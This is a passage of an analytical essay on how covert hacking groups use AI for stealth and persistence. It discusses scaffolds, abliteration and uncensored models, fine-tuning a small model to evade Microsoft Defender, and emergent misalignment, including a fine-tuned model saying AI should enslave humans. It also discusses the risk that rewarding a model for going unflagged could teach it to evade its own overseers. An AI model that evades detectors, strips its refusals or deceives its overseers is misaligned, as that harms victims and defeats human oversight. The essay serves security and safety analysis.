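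Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. This claim is about tools that recognise known malware and does not extend to analysts who notice strange behaviour on a network. Most of the group's other concealment was conventional. For example, it adjusted its software so that victims would not notice it copying their WhatsApp conversations, and some of its malware blocked security updates. Anthropic is the main source for all of this, but it notes that Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026.

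### Agents that keep notes and work unattended

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 used files and timetables for persistence. Its workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. At least two of its operators were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a Chinese security company, but the group still targeted about 50 organisations.

A language model does not remember previous sessions unless someone gives it a record of them. GTG-10007's scaffold saved target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each operation, so a new session could pick up where the last one stopped. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, such as military documents and contract postings. Some of the research continued while the operators were away.

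The humans built and adjusted these workflows, read the output, and took part in the intrusions. Their hands-on work targeted only victims in China, although the automated reconnaissance covered foreign governments in several regions.

An operation like this can last for months even if no agent runs for longer than a session. The agents kept working because a schedule restarted them and the files contained their instructions. If the operators had cancelled the schedule, the agents would have stopped, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any agent tried to prevent that.

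The group also approached stealth indirectly. In one of its main projects, it looked for flaws in a major security product that organisations use to detect intruders. Claude found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own lab. Such flaws can help an attacker hide from anyone who relies on the product, and looking for them takes the same skills as looking for flaws in any other software.

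### Knowledge and help on demand

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes attackers experimenting with a library of more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Someone had condensed the cases into an add-on for Claude Code. The add-on puts material from the library into the model's input, and the model uses it as a guide while reading new code. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, as training on the same cases would.

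Google says that the library can steer the model towards flaws in a program's logic that it might otherwise fail to prioritise, which suggests that the library mostly directs an ability the model already has. Google doesn't say how much difference the library made, and the cases are about finding flaws, which isn't in itself stealth or persistence. But the example matters because specialist knowledge is one of the main things a covert user might otherwise have to pay a developer to train into a model.

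Some attempts to get stealth from stock models were crude. Google also found malware that a model had padded with harmless-looking code. Groups with links to Russia used it against Ukrainian organisations. One program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. In another, CANFAIL, the model undermined the disguise by leaving comments that pointed out which blocks of code were not in use.

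PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses a model for persistence. The security company ESET discovered it, and Google later analysed it. The program sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini, a model on Google's servers, which replies with the taps and swipes needed to reach a goal, such as pinning the program in the list of recent apps to help it keep running. Gemini only has to work out where a button is, which requires no knowledge of persistence, and the instructions give it an innocent role so that it will cooperate. The model was a light version of Gemini 2.5, much less capable than the best models of 2026.

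The program does the rest with ordinary code, which stops the victim from pressing the uninstall button and lets the operators restart the program remotely if the phone has been inactive. The operators can also replace the key the program uses to reach Gemini if Google blocks the old one. Google disabled the assets connected with the program and found no apps containing it in its official store.

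### Who the stealth and persistence work against

The table below sorts the main cases by both meanings of stealth and both meanings of persistence. It leaves out the vulnerability library, which does not directly help with either.

| Case | Stealth towards targets | Stealth towards overseers | Persistence in a victim's system | Persistence of the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Little on record | Operators hid their purpose from Claude and Anthropic | Backdoor account | None reported; saved notes let the operators resume |
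| GTG-20006 | Agents rebuilt malware until security products missed it | None reported | Agents registered the group's devices in victims' accounts | None reported |
| GTG-10007 | Research into flaws in a product that detects intruders | None reported | None reported | None reported; a schedule restarted the agents |
| PROMPTSPY | Some camouflage | A false role gets requests past Gemini's safeguards | Stays installed and blocks removal | Partly, because the malware contains an agent |

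Nearly all of the stealth and persistence was used against victims. In the two cases where something got past an overseer, people had deceived the model through the instructions they wrote. These cases therefore give little evidence that covert users are drawing out the abilities that people fear in a misaligned AI.

PROMPTSPY is the closest to an exception, because its agent module runs on the phone and is part of the foothold, as in an AI worm. But it doesn't resist its operators, and the model that makes its decisions runs on Google's servers, so Google can refuse its requests.

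### Is a scaffold an ability in its own right?

One could object that this distinction between scaffold and weights is too sharp, because a scaffold also seems to be a lasting ability, just stored outside the weights. A scaffold that makes a clumsy model discreet is useful every time someone runs it, and people can copy it, improve it and attach it to newer models.

The best evidence for this comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten human professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five of the ten humans when it ran in ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built. It beat two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, and came last in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. Claude Code refused the task, but the same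 Claude model accepted it when run in ARTEMIS. The researchers have publicly released ARTEMIS's code.

ARTEMIS made almost no difference on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% with it and 45.9% with the CyAgent scaffold. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS improves a model's planning and execution on large, messy networks but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. That fits GTG-1002, whose framework handled the planning and record-keeping while Claude did the technical work.

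Researchers disagree about whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software projects, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a similar pattern in shorter software tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%, although that range mixes two models. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which studied general research and reasoning tasks, found that the choice of scaffold could move an Opus model's score by as much as 28 points. The most capable Anthropic model in that study gained the most from structured scaffolds on harder questions. None of the three measured stealth, and intrusions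 into live networks are probably closer to the long, untidy tasks on which scaffolds help a lot.

The objection is right that the danger to victims is the same whether an intruder's skill is in the model's weights or in a folder of scripts. But the location matters for the worry about misaligned frontier models. When GTG-20006 improved its rebuilding workflow, the copies of Claude working elsewhere did not get better at evasion. A misaligned model would have to obtain or write such a scaffold, and would need somewhere to run it.

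Building a scaffold is becoming less of an obstacle. Frameworks like ARTEMIS are free to download, and a model with internet access and permission to run code could download one itself. Klein said skilled humans built GTG-1002's framework in 2025, but scaffolds are software, and models have since become much better at writing software. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues warned of a time when people with little skill can build and run expert-level scaffolds, presumably with a model doing most of the building.

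The cases therefore support premise 2 as a description of how covert users work. They support the stronger conclusion much less, because Claude itself worked out what to change in GTG-20006's malware.

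## What does light fine-tuning add, and when does it pay?

A scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change them. Light fine-tuning is cheap, yet few of the covert users on record seem to have tried it. Either it adds little that they want, or the people who do it rarely get caught.

Fine-tuning can have three different effects. It can make a model answer requests it would have refused. It can make an ability that the model already has more reliable, for example by raising its success rate from one attempt in fifty to one in two. Or it can create an ability that the model did not have. Only this third effect would give covert users something that general training had not already supplied. People often confuse the three because, in each case, a model that was no help with a crime becomes helpful.

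### Removing refusals

The cheapest way to remove refusals, called abliteration, needs no further training. Researchers found that refusals depend largely on one "direction" in a model's internal activity, a pattern of numbers that appears when the model is about to refuse. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern.

Uncensoring a model used to take some expertise, but in late 2025 a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that the number of new uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before Heretic's release to about 338 after it. Users can also rent an uncensored model instead of running one themselves. Venice.ai charges $0.20 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that its model reads.

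In an earlier paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face. The site hosted about 700,000 language models, too many to test one by one, so they built a graph linking 17,104 models to the models and datasets they came from. They started with 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored and used machine learning to predict from these links which others were uncensored. A model fine-tuned on a collection of toxic answers, for instance, was probably uncensored. This method identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

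Very little of this involved serious training. About 75% of the models were copies of other uncensored models, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Another 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning on uncensored data, 744 from merging models and 548 from abliteration. Of the 562 models whose makers explained how they had trained them, 523 were trained with light methods that adjust only a small part of the model, and for 39 the makers adjusted the whole model.

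Only 413 of the models, or under 4%, were advertised for offensive cybersecurity, compared with 3,446 for sexual role-play. Lin and colleagues also found 281 applications that used uncensored models and classed 57 of them as built for malicious services, fewer than the "hundreds of malicious applications" mentioned in the study's abstract. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study's most striking figure, 19 million downloads of a single model, is for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that never had safeguards to remove.

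10a Labs found more malicious use in its later survey, which runs to March 2026. It classed 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious. A language model classified them and no human checked its accuracy, so the percentage is rough. The survey is more informative about how the hacking tools worked. Their makers took weights that somebody else had already altered and added the malicious part through prompts, tools and the interface. So even people who use modified models mostly rely on others to modify them.

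Removing refusals makes models answer far more harmful requests. In tests by Lin and colleagues, training or fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from about 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from about 13% to 68%. But these figures measure how often models answer, not how good the answers are, and a model that no longer refuses can still write malware that doesn't run.

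Abliteration can also have side effects. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared the original and abliterated versions of two open models, Gemma and Qwen, using an identical prompt. Abliteration made Gemma less confident in its decisions and Qwen more confident. Such a shift may not matter much in a chatbot, but it could matter to someone who lets an agent decide by itself whether to continue an intrusion.

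### OpenAI's attempt to build a dangerous version of its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then trained the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own methods.

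The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities held up. They then used more reinforcement learning to make it as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and expert material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into or decodes something to find a hidden string of text.

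The biology training substantially improved the model's scores on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally did better than three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though the researchers had not fine-tuned those in the same way.

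In cybersecurity, the training achieved almost nothing. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, neither model solved any of five simulated networks that required chaining several steps together. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

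Wallace and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Its remaining failures came mostly from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and some extra practice on hacking puzzles didn't correct the weaknesses that remained.

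The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer might accept this. But the researchers point out that it would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system, where failed attempts can set off alarms.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to hope for a reassuring answer. But it asked for outside review, and one reviewer, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no real unknown software flaws, and that their scaffolds were simple.

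The bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't test stealth. A player wins a capture-the-flag challenge by finding the hidden text, even if their methods would be easy to detect. The result is also from 2025. A stronger open-weight model would make fewer of the basic mistakes that held gpt-oss back, so hacking practice might help it more, or it might already be so good that practice would help even less. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would eventually reach the High level if progress continued.

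### A small model that learned evasion

The best evidence that light fine-tuning can teach a model to write malware that evades detection comes from Outflank, a company that sells evasive hacking tools to professionals who test organisations' defences. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes how its researcher Kyle Avery trained a small open-weight model to write one type of malware that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product. He started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about one hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek R1.

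Avery trained the model with reinforcement learning against the product itself. An automatic system ran each program the model wrote and rewarded the model when the program worked and raised fewer or less serious alerts. By the end of training, just over 8% of the model's attempts produced a working program that raised no alert. That rate was well above those of the much larger general models Avery tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

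The training was also cheap. In *Training Specialist Models*, his slides for the Black Hat security conference, Avery (2025) put the computing cost at $250 for an initial round of supervised training and $1,100 for the reinforcement learning. Windows Central (2025) reported that the project cost $1,500 to $1,600 in total and took about three months of his time.

Some improvements cost even less. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, to improve a hacking agent that already scored 58% on a set of test challenges. That would cost about $20 at the rate Avery paid, yet the agent improved significantly. But the attacker could choose how to spend the budget, and refining the prompt worked better than repeated attempts, so some of the gain required no change to the weights.

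Outflank's result is closer to creating an ability than anything in OpenAI's experiment. The initial training included examples of this type of malware that Avery had generated with DeepSeek R1, but he deliberately removed the few that got past Defender. The model therefore had no successful examples to copy and learned to evade Defender by trial and error. But R1 had evaded Defender a few times without any such training, so a general model already had the ability in a weak form. The small Qwen model might have had it too. Testing this would require letting the original model try hundreds or thousands of times, but Avery instead compared his model with bigger ones.

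The experiment covers one product and one step in an intrusion. Getting a file past a security program is also much easier than staying hidden in a network for months while people look for you. Outflank sells evasion, so the result is good publicity for it, and Microsoft can update its product. Even so, the experiment rules out cost as an explanation for why covert users seem to train so little. This kind of stealth also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can automatically check whether a security product has raised an alert.

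A more likely explanation is that they have an easier option. GTG-20006's agents used the same kind of feedback to rebuild its malware without training anything. Its workflow could also respond to an updated product immediately, whereas a fine-tuned model might need more training.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or sharpen them?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mostly makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it only makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at every problem.

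Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model solves a problem on 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 30% per attempt. The trained model is thirty times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts both models will usually succeed. If the original model catches up like this, it already had the ability.

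Yue and colleagues found that the original models caught up with the trained ones, and then usually overtook them, as both got more tries. On one mathematics test, the original version of a large model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when both had 128 tries. The researchers also read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found that most weren't lucky guesses. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new reasoning patterns because the model learned from a stronger one.

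Other researchers objected to pass@k as a measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a version that checks the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and argued that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle and found that trained models could combine familiar steps in ways they had not seen in training, which pass@k scores alone did not reveal.

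A further problem with the early studies was that nobody knew exactly what the models had learned in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. When pre-training had covered a type of problem well, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable but did not extend the range of problems they could solve. It did extend that range when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. The models also needed to have seen a context in pre-training to transfer their skills to it. They failed when 0.1% of the pre-training examples used that context, but 1% was enough.

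Intrusions require an agent to take many steps and react to what it finds, so experiments on single-answer problems may be a poor guide to them. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a small model that could search for information. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 out of 100 at least once in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions lowered the number to 73. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what an agent can do, but the net gain was only four questions, in one small model, and the original model might have solved some of the five new ones with more attempts.

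The broadest recent test suggests that training mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or getting the right answer more consistently. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that seemed to fall into this group, only 3.5% of them did.

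Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what training adds depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution more common. If it can do each step but never combines them, it may learn to, although in Qu's experiments with small models this often failed until the model had seen worked examples. If it lacks one of the steps, it will usually need other training first. This seems right, and it fits the two security experiments. Writing a program that evades a scanner probably combines things a coding model can already do, whereas gpt-oss lacked some of the planning and persistence that a long intrusion requires.

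Making a model more reliable at something it can already sometimes do may be nearly as valuable to a covert user as a new ability. A mathematician can let a model try a problem 256 times and keep the best answer, but an intruder on a guarded network may get only one or two chances. Raising the success rate from 1% to 30% would make a useless tool dangerous, even if a researcher measuring pass@256 could hardly tell the two models apart.

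The dispute matters more for where frontier models get their skills. If light fine-tuning mostly sharpens existing abilities, then a covert user who makes a model stealthier this way is using an ability the model already had from general training. Larger frontier models, with broader training, presumably have at least as much of that ability. Like the evasion users get by prompting, this would count against the stronger conclusion that frontier models will lack these skills.

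### When fine-tuning changes more than the user intended

Fine-tuning a model to do one harmful thing can make it behave badly in other ways, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant gave them code with security flaws without disclosing the flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave sinister answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a set of questions that the researchers had selected.

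When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of assistant would write such answers. Insecure code suggests a malicious character when it harms a user who trusts the assistant, but not when it helps a teacher.

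Covert users' training data would probably be closer to the second case, since the model would be giving them malware they had asked for. Betley and colleagues also tested models that had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and found them much less misaligned than the one trained on hidden flaws. So the thousands of uncensored models in circulation will not necessarily act against their users. But training a model to deceive people, for example by running scams under a false identity, might be closer to the original experiment.

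Through this effect, a group that fine-tunes a private model to evade detection might unintentionally also give it a tendency to deceive the group itself, which would combine the two things people fear in a misaligned AI. That would endanger the group and perhaps others, particularly if the model were part of a worm. The risk would also give a careful group, such as a spy service, a reason not to change the weights, since it would have little use for a tool it couldn't trust.

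### What the training would have to earn

Training is only worth its cost if the model earns more than the alternatives would, for long enough to pay the money back. Suppose training costs C, the user carries out N operations a month, and the model stays ahead of free alternatives for m months. Then the extra gain per operation must be at least

C ÷ (N × m)

How long the lead lasts depends on how fast free models improve. By Kommersant's figure, open-weight models take 5 to 13 months to catch up with closed ones. If a criminal fine-tuned an open-weight model to match a new closed one in three months, the time Avery took, it would be another 2 to 10 months before a free download was just as good.

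The table below assumes 20 operations a month, a criminal subscription at the $300 a month that the sellers of Xanthorox charged, and $1,550 of computing for a small fine-tune like Avery's. The third row adds three months of a specialist's time at an assumed $10,000 a month. The fourth uses the bottom of the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker, and the last uses $200 million, towards the low end for a leading model.

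| Option | Cost | Gain needed per operation if the lead lasts 10 months | Gain needed per operation if it lasts 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $300 a month | $15 | $15 |
| Small fine-tune, computing only | $1,550 | $8 | $39 |
| Small fine-tune, with labour | $31,550 | $158 | $789 |
| Large fine-tune, computing only | $1 million | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Training a frontier model | $200 million | $1 million | $5 million |

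Labour makes up about 95% of the cost of the small fine-tune. The total falls within the $5,000 to $50,000 that forum members expected a good local model to cost. Most people on those forums can't spare three months of a specialist's time, and they have cheap alternatives, although subscriptions are risky. When Cisco Talos tried to access FraudGPT, the login didn't work and the seller asked for cryptocurrency to fix it.

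But $31,550 is not much for a successful extortion gang. Even if it attacked only one victim a month, it would need an extra $3,155 to $15,775 from each. The Russian-speaking actor GTG-50020 wanted at least $1.5 million for one victim's data. It may never have received the money, but the amount suggests that cost alone wouldn't stop such a group from fine-tuning.

The benefit of light fine-tuning is how much more a group earns with it than it would with a jailbroken commercial model and a good scaffold. There is no reliable public figure for that difference. OpenAI's experiment suggests that it was close to zero for general hacking in 2025. Outflank's experiment suggests that it could be substantial for getting past a particular security product, at least until the product changes or a better general model comes out.

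Training a frontier model is not a realistic option for criminals. To break even, a gang would need at least a million dollars more from each of 200 operations, and that figure rests on the generous assumption that the frontier model has the same useful life of two to ten months. A model that only matched the best commercial ones would bring in little extra, since the gang could already use those through stolen accounts.

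### Who has a reason to train

Light fine-tuning makes most sense for people who can spread its cost over many operations. For example, a seller who disguises malware for hundreds of customers could earn back the cost of a small fine-tune with a slightly higher success rate. Yet the evasion seller in Check Point's digest had decided against local models. Outflank did fine-tune a model, but it has legal customers and could use the work as publicity.

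Light fine-tuning can also be worthwhile for groups that carry out few operations but gain a great deal from each. Some of these groups also have reason to prefer a private model because the developer of a hosted one can see what they are doing. A state intelligence service has both reasons, and it can afford the large fine-tune in the table as well as the small one.

Ordinary criminals do better to wait for general models to improve. The skills gpt-oss lacked were general ones, such as using tools properly and not stopping too soon, and developers are improving those for all their customers. Criminals who want a specialist model can often download one that someone else has trained. Talos reports that WhiteRabbitNeo, which its makers market to security teams, is popular with criminals. Outflank has put its own model on Hugging Face for anyone to use.

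When someone fine-tunes a model, they change only their own copy. Avery's training made one copy of Qwen better at evading Microsoft's product but did not change Alibaba's own Qwen models.

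## Does covert use change what frontier developers train for?

Only Alibaba can change future Qwen models, and premise 3 of the reply is that covert users don't cause developers to make such changes.

To train a model for a customer's task, a developer needs enough money to make the work worthwhile, a specification of what the customer wants, data or practice tasks to train on, and a way to score the model's attempts (a reward). A software company can supply all four openly. Covert users have particular trouble with the specification, because anyone who tells a developer they need malware that evades antivirus software is likely to lose their account.

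### Money that comes without a request

Covert users who steal access don't pay the developer themselves, and hackers have automated the theft. A French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a suspected affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that programmers had left in the code.

Other covert users do pay. If each of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had paid $200 a month for a year, Anthropic would have received about $2 million. That is 1% of the $200 million a leading model might cost to train, but more than enough to pay for a specialised fine-tune. The true figure could be much lower, because many accounts probably lasted only a few weeks, or much higher, because Anthropic doesn't catch everyone.

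How much covert users pay matters less than whether the developer can tell what they are paying for. A spy's subscription looks the same as a web designer's, so as long as the spy stays hidden, the developer doesn't learn that anyone is paying for evasion. If it finds out, it bans the account and the revenue stops. Covert users' money therefore helps pay for whatever the developer was already going to train, as other customers' money does.

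### What developers do with the conversations

Conversations are a more plausible route into training, because they can contain a specification, data and even a reward. When GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware, for example, the sessions presumably recorded many versions of the code and whether security products flagged each one. If Anthropic trained Claude on those sessions and treated not being flagged as success, it would teach Claude to evade security products. The main obstacle to such training is the companies' rules about data.

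Those rules are strictest for business customers and for people who connect their own software to a model through an API. Anthropic promises in *Is my data used for model training?* not to train on these customers' data by default, and OpenAI has had the same default for its API since March 2023. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google doesn't use prompts from paying API customers to improve its products. It reserves the right to train on prompts from the free version, as it told users of its Gemini coding tool in 2025.

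Individual subscribers have less protection. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Since October 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy has let it train on consumers' chats and coding sessions with their permission, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Google can use Gemini chats to improve its models while the "Keep activity" setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

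Anthropic may use consumer conversations that it flags for safety review to get better at catching violations, whether or not the user has agreed to model training. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, this includes training models for its Safeguards team. The table below also draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for conversation retention periods.

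| Product | Does ordinary use train the company's models? | What happens to flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | If the user allows it | Anthropic may train safeguards on them, and keeps them for up to two years and their risk scores for up to seven |
| Claude, API | Not by default | Anthropic may keep them beyond the usual 30 days to enforce its rules |
| ChatGPT, individual plans | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI's training policy has no separate rule |
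| OpenAI, API | Not by default | OpenAI usually keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm |
| Gemini apps | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Google keeps chats that staff have reviewed for up to three years, and may use misuse to update its safety filters |

Some covert users fall under consumer terms and others under business terms. About 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, which can run on either a consumer or a business account. A hacker with a stolen API key is covered by the victim's business terms, so Anthropic wouldn't train on the conversations by default. OpenAI might train on the conversations of someone who abuses free trials of ChatGPT, because consumer terms apply.

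Some covert conversations have therefore probably entered ordinary training, especially ones that nobody flagged. But those conversations often escape notice because they look innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware called HONESTCUE that prompts Gemini for code to download and run another program. Google thought the request was unlikely to look malicious by itself. If Google trained on that exchange, Gemini would get a little more training in ordinary programming.

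Cover stories make it more plausible that covert use affects training. A session in which an attacker falsely claimed to have permission, like those in Cisco Talos' logs, might contain real evasion techniques that no filter caught. OpenAI removes some harmful material from its training data using safety classifiers, which are models that sort content by how harmful it is. The same false claims could presumably lead these classifiers to misclassify a session as harmless. Even then, OpenAI would seldom know whether the malware had worked, so it would have the session as data but no reward signal for training. Google's reviewers judge answers and suggest better ones, but a reviewer who recognised malware would presumably mark it as harmful.

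A covert user could supply a weak reward by clicking the thumbs-up button. Anthropic may train on conversations that users rate this way, even those from business customers. But clicking the button sends Anthropic the whole conversation, which it keeps for up to five years, and somebody planning a break-in has little reason to share that.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check that companies follow these rules. The companies do have a strong commercial reason to keep their promises to business customers, many of whom handle confidential records. The rules for consumers are less reassuring. Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly prevent it from using a flagged chat in ordinary training if the user had turned model training on.

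Developers are now collecting more data about misuse while keeping it apart from ordinary training. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, its most capable, for 30 days, even for businesses whose previous agreements meant Anthropic kept nothing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that state espionage and other large operations may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on this data, as users noted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum thread by lebovic.

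OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated monitoring that shows the company's staff only the type and severity of a suspected violation. OpenAI would therefore have no malware from customers on that system to train on.

### When developers train on the misuse they catch

Google and Anthropic both use detected misuse to improve their defences. Google DeepMind used what it learned from state hackers to strengthen "both classifiers and the model itself", so that Gemini would refuse to help with similar attacks. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and build intrusion tools. The group's activity triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with its attempts to create forbidden capabilities. In a case like this, the covert user's requests show the developer what the model should refuse and provide training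 data, and the developer rewards the model for refusing.

Anthropic has mostly described improvements to monitoring. Guru and colleagues report that the company updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users and expanded its probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. It is also developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves. Anthropic can improve its probes and separate classifiers without changing the main model's weights. But Guru and colleagues add that their findings shape how Anthropic builds Claude, which could include training it to refuse.

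Refusal training might teach a model something about attack techniques, because the model has to recognise a technique in order to refuse to help with it. No public study seems to have measured this side effect. Developers usually score only the model's answer in refusal training, so the model practises refusing but not writing malware. It may still get better at recognising what looks suspicious, which is useful to someone trying to avoid suspicion. The effect is probably small for a frontier model, because its pre-training data will already include a great deal about evasion.

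Refusal training doesn't remove much ability either, as the uncensored open-weight models show. So when developers respond to detected misuse with refusal training, the model becomes less likely to help with evasion, but its skill at evasion stays about the same.

A more serious side effect could arise if a company rewarded its model whenever its misuse detectors flagged nothing. The model might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave in ways that the detectors miss. This would resemble training a model on a practice network with an intrusion detector, except that the detector would belong to the model's own overseers. It would be a more direct route from covert use to stealth towards overseers than anything a criminal could buy, but neither Google nor Anthropic describes training its models this way.

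### Benchmarks and bought practice tasks

Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) influence training because high scores help sell models. Anthropic tells security customers that its model ranks first on CyberGym, a test of finding real software vulnerabilities. Covert users do not decide which scores a company advertises.

Some benchmarks besides StealthBench now include stealth. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the company's tests of OpenAI's model on several kinds of hacking tasks. One category, Evasion, requires the model to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

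A developer could turn such a test into training by using its scoring rule as a reward. A test prompted by concern about criminals and spies would then train the model in stealth. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has done this with Irregular's tasks. Developers have a good reason not to, because a test of dangerous abilities no longer gives a fair result once the model has practised on it.

Developers also buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning from outside suppliers. Hacking suits this market because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The contents of these purchases are mostly confidential, so some could reward stealth. But the developer, as the buyer, decides what to order. A spy agency could in theory sell stealth tasks through a front company, but the developer could see what the tasks rewarded and would have to want them before buying.

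### Buyers who can ask openly

The main objection to premise 3 is that covert users aren't the only people who want these skills. Companies hire penetration testers to look for ways into their systems, and some also use red teams, which imitate real attackers to see whether anyone notices. Red teams need stealth for this, and sometimes persistence. They can sign contracts under their own names, tell developers what they need and complain when a model refuses.

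There is clearly demand for models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers them to approved security professionals. The company aims to decide on applications from testing firms and red teams within two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays.

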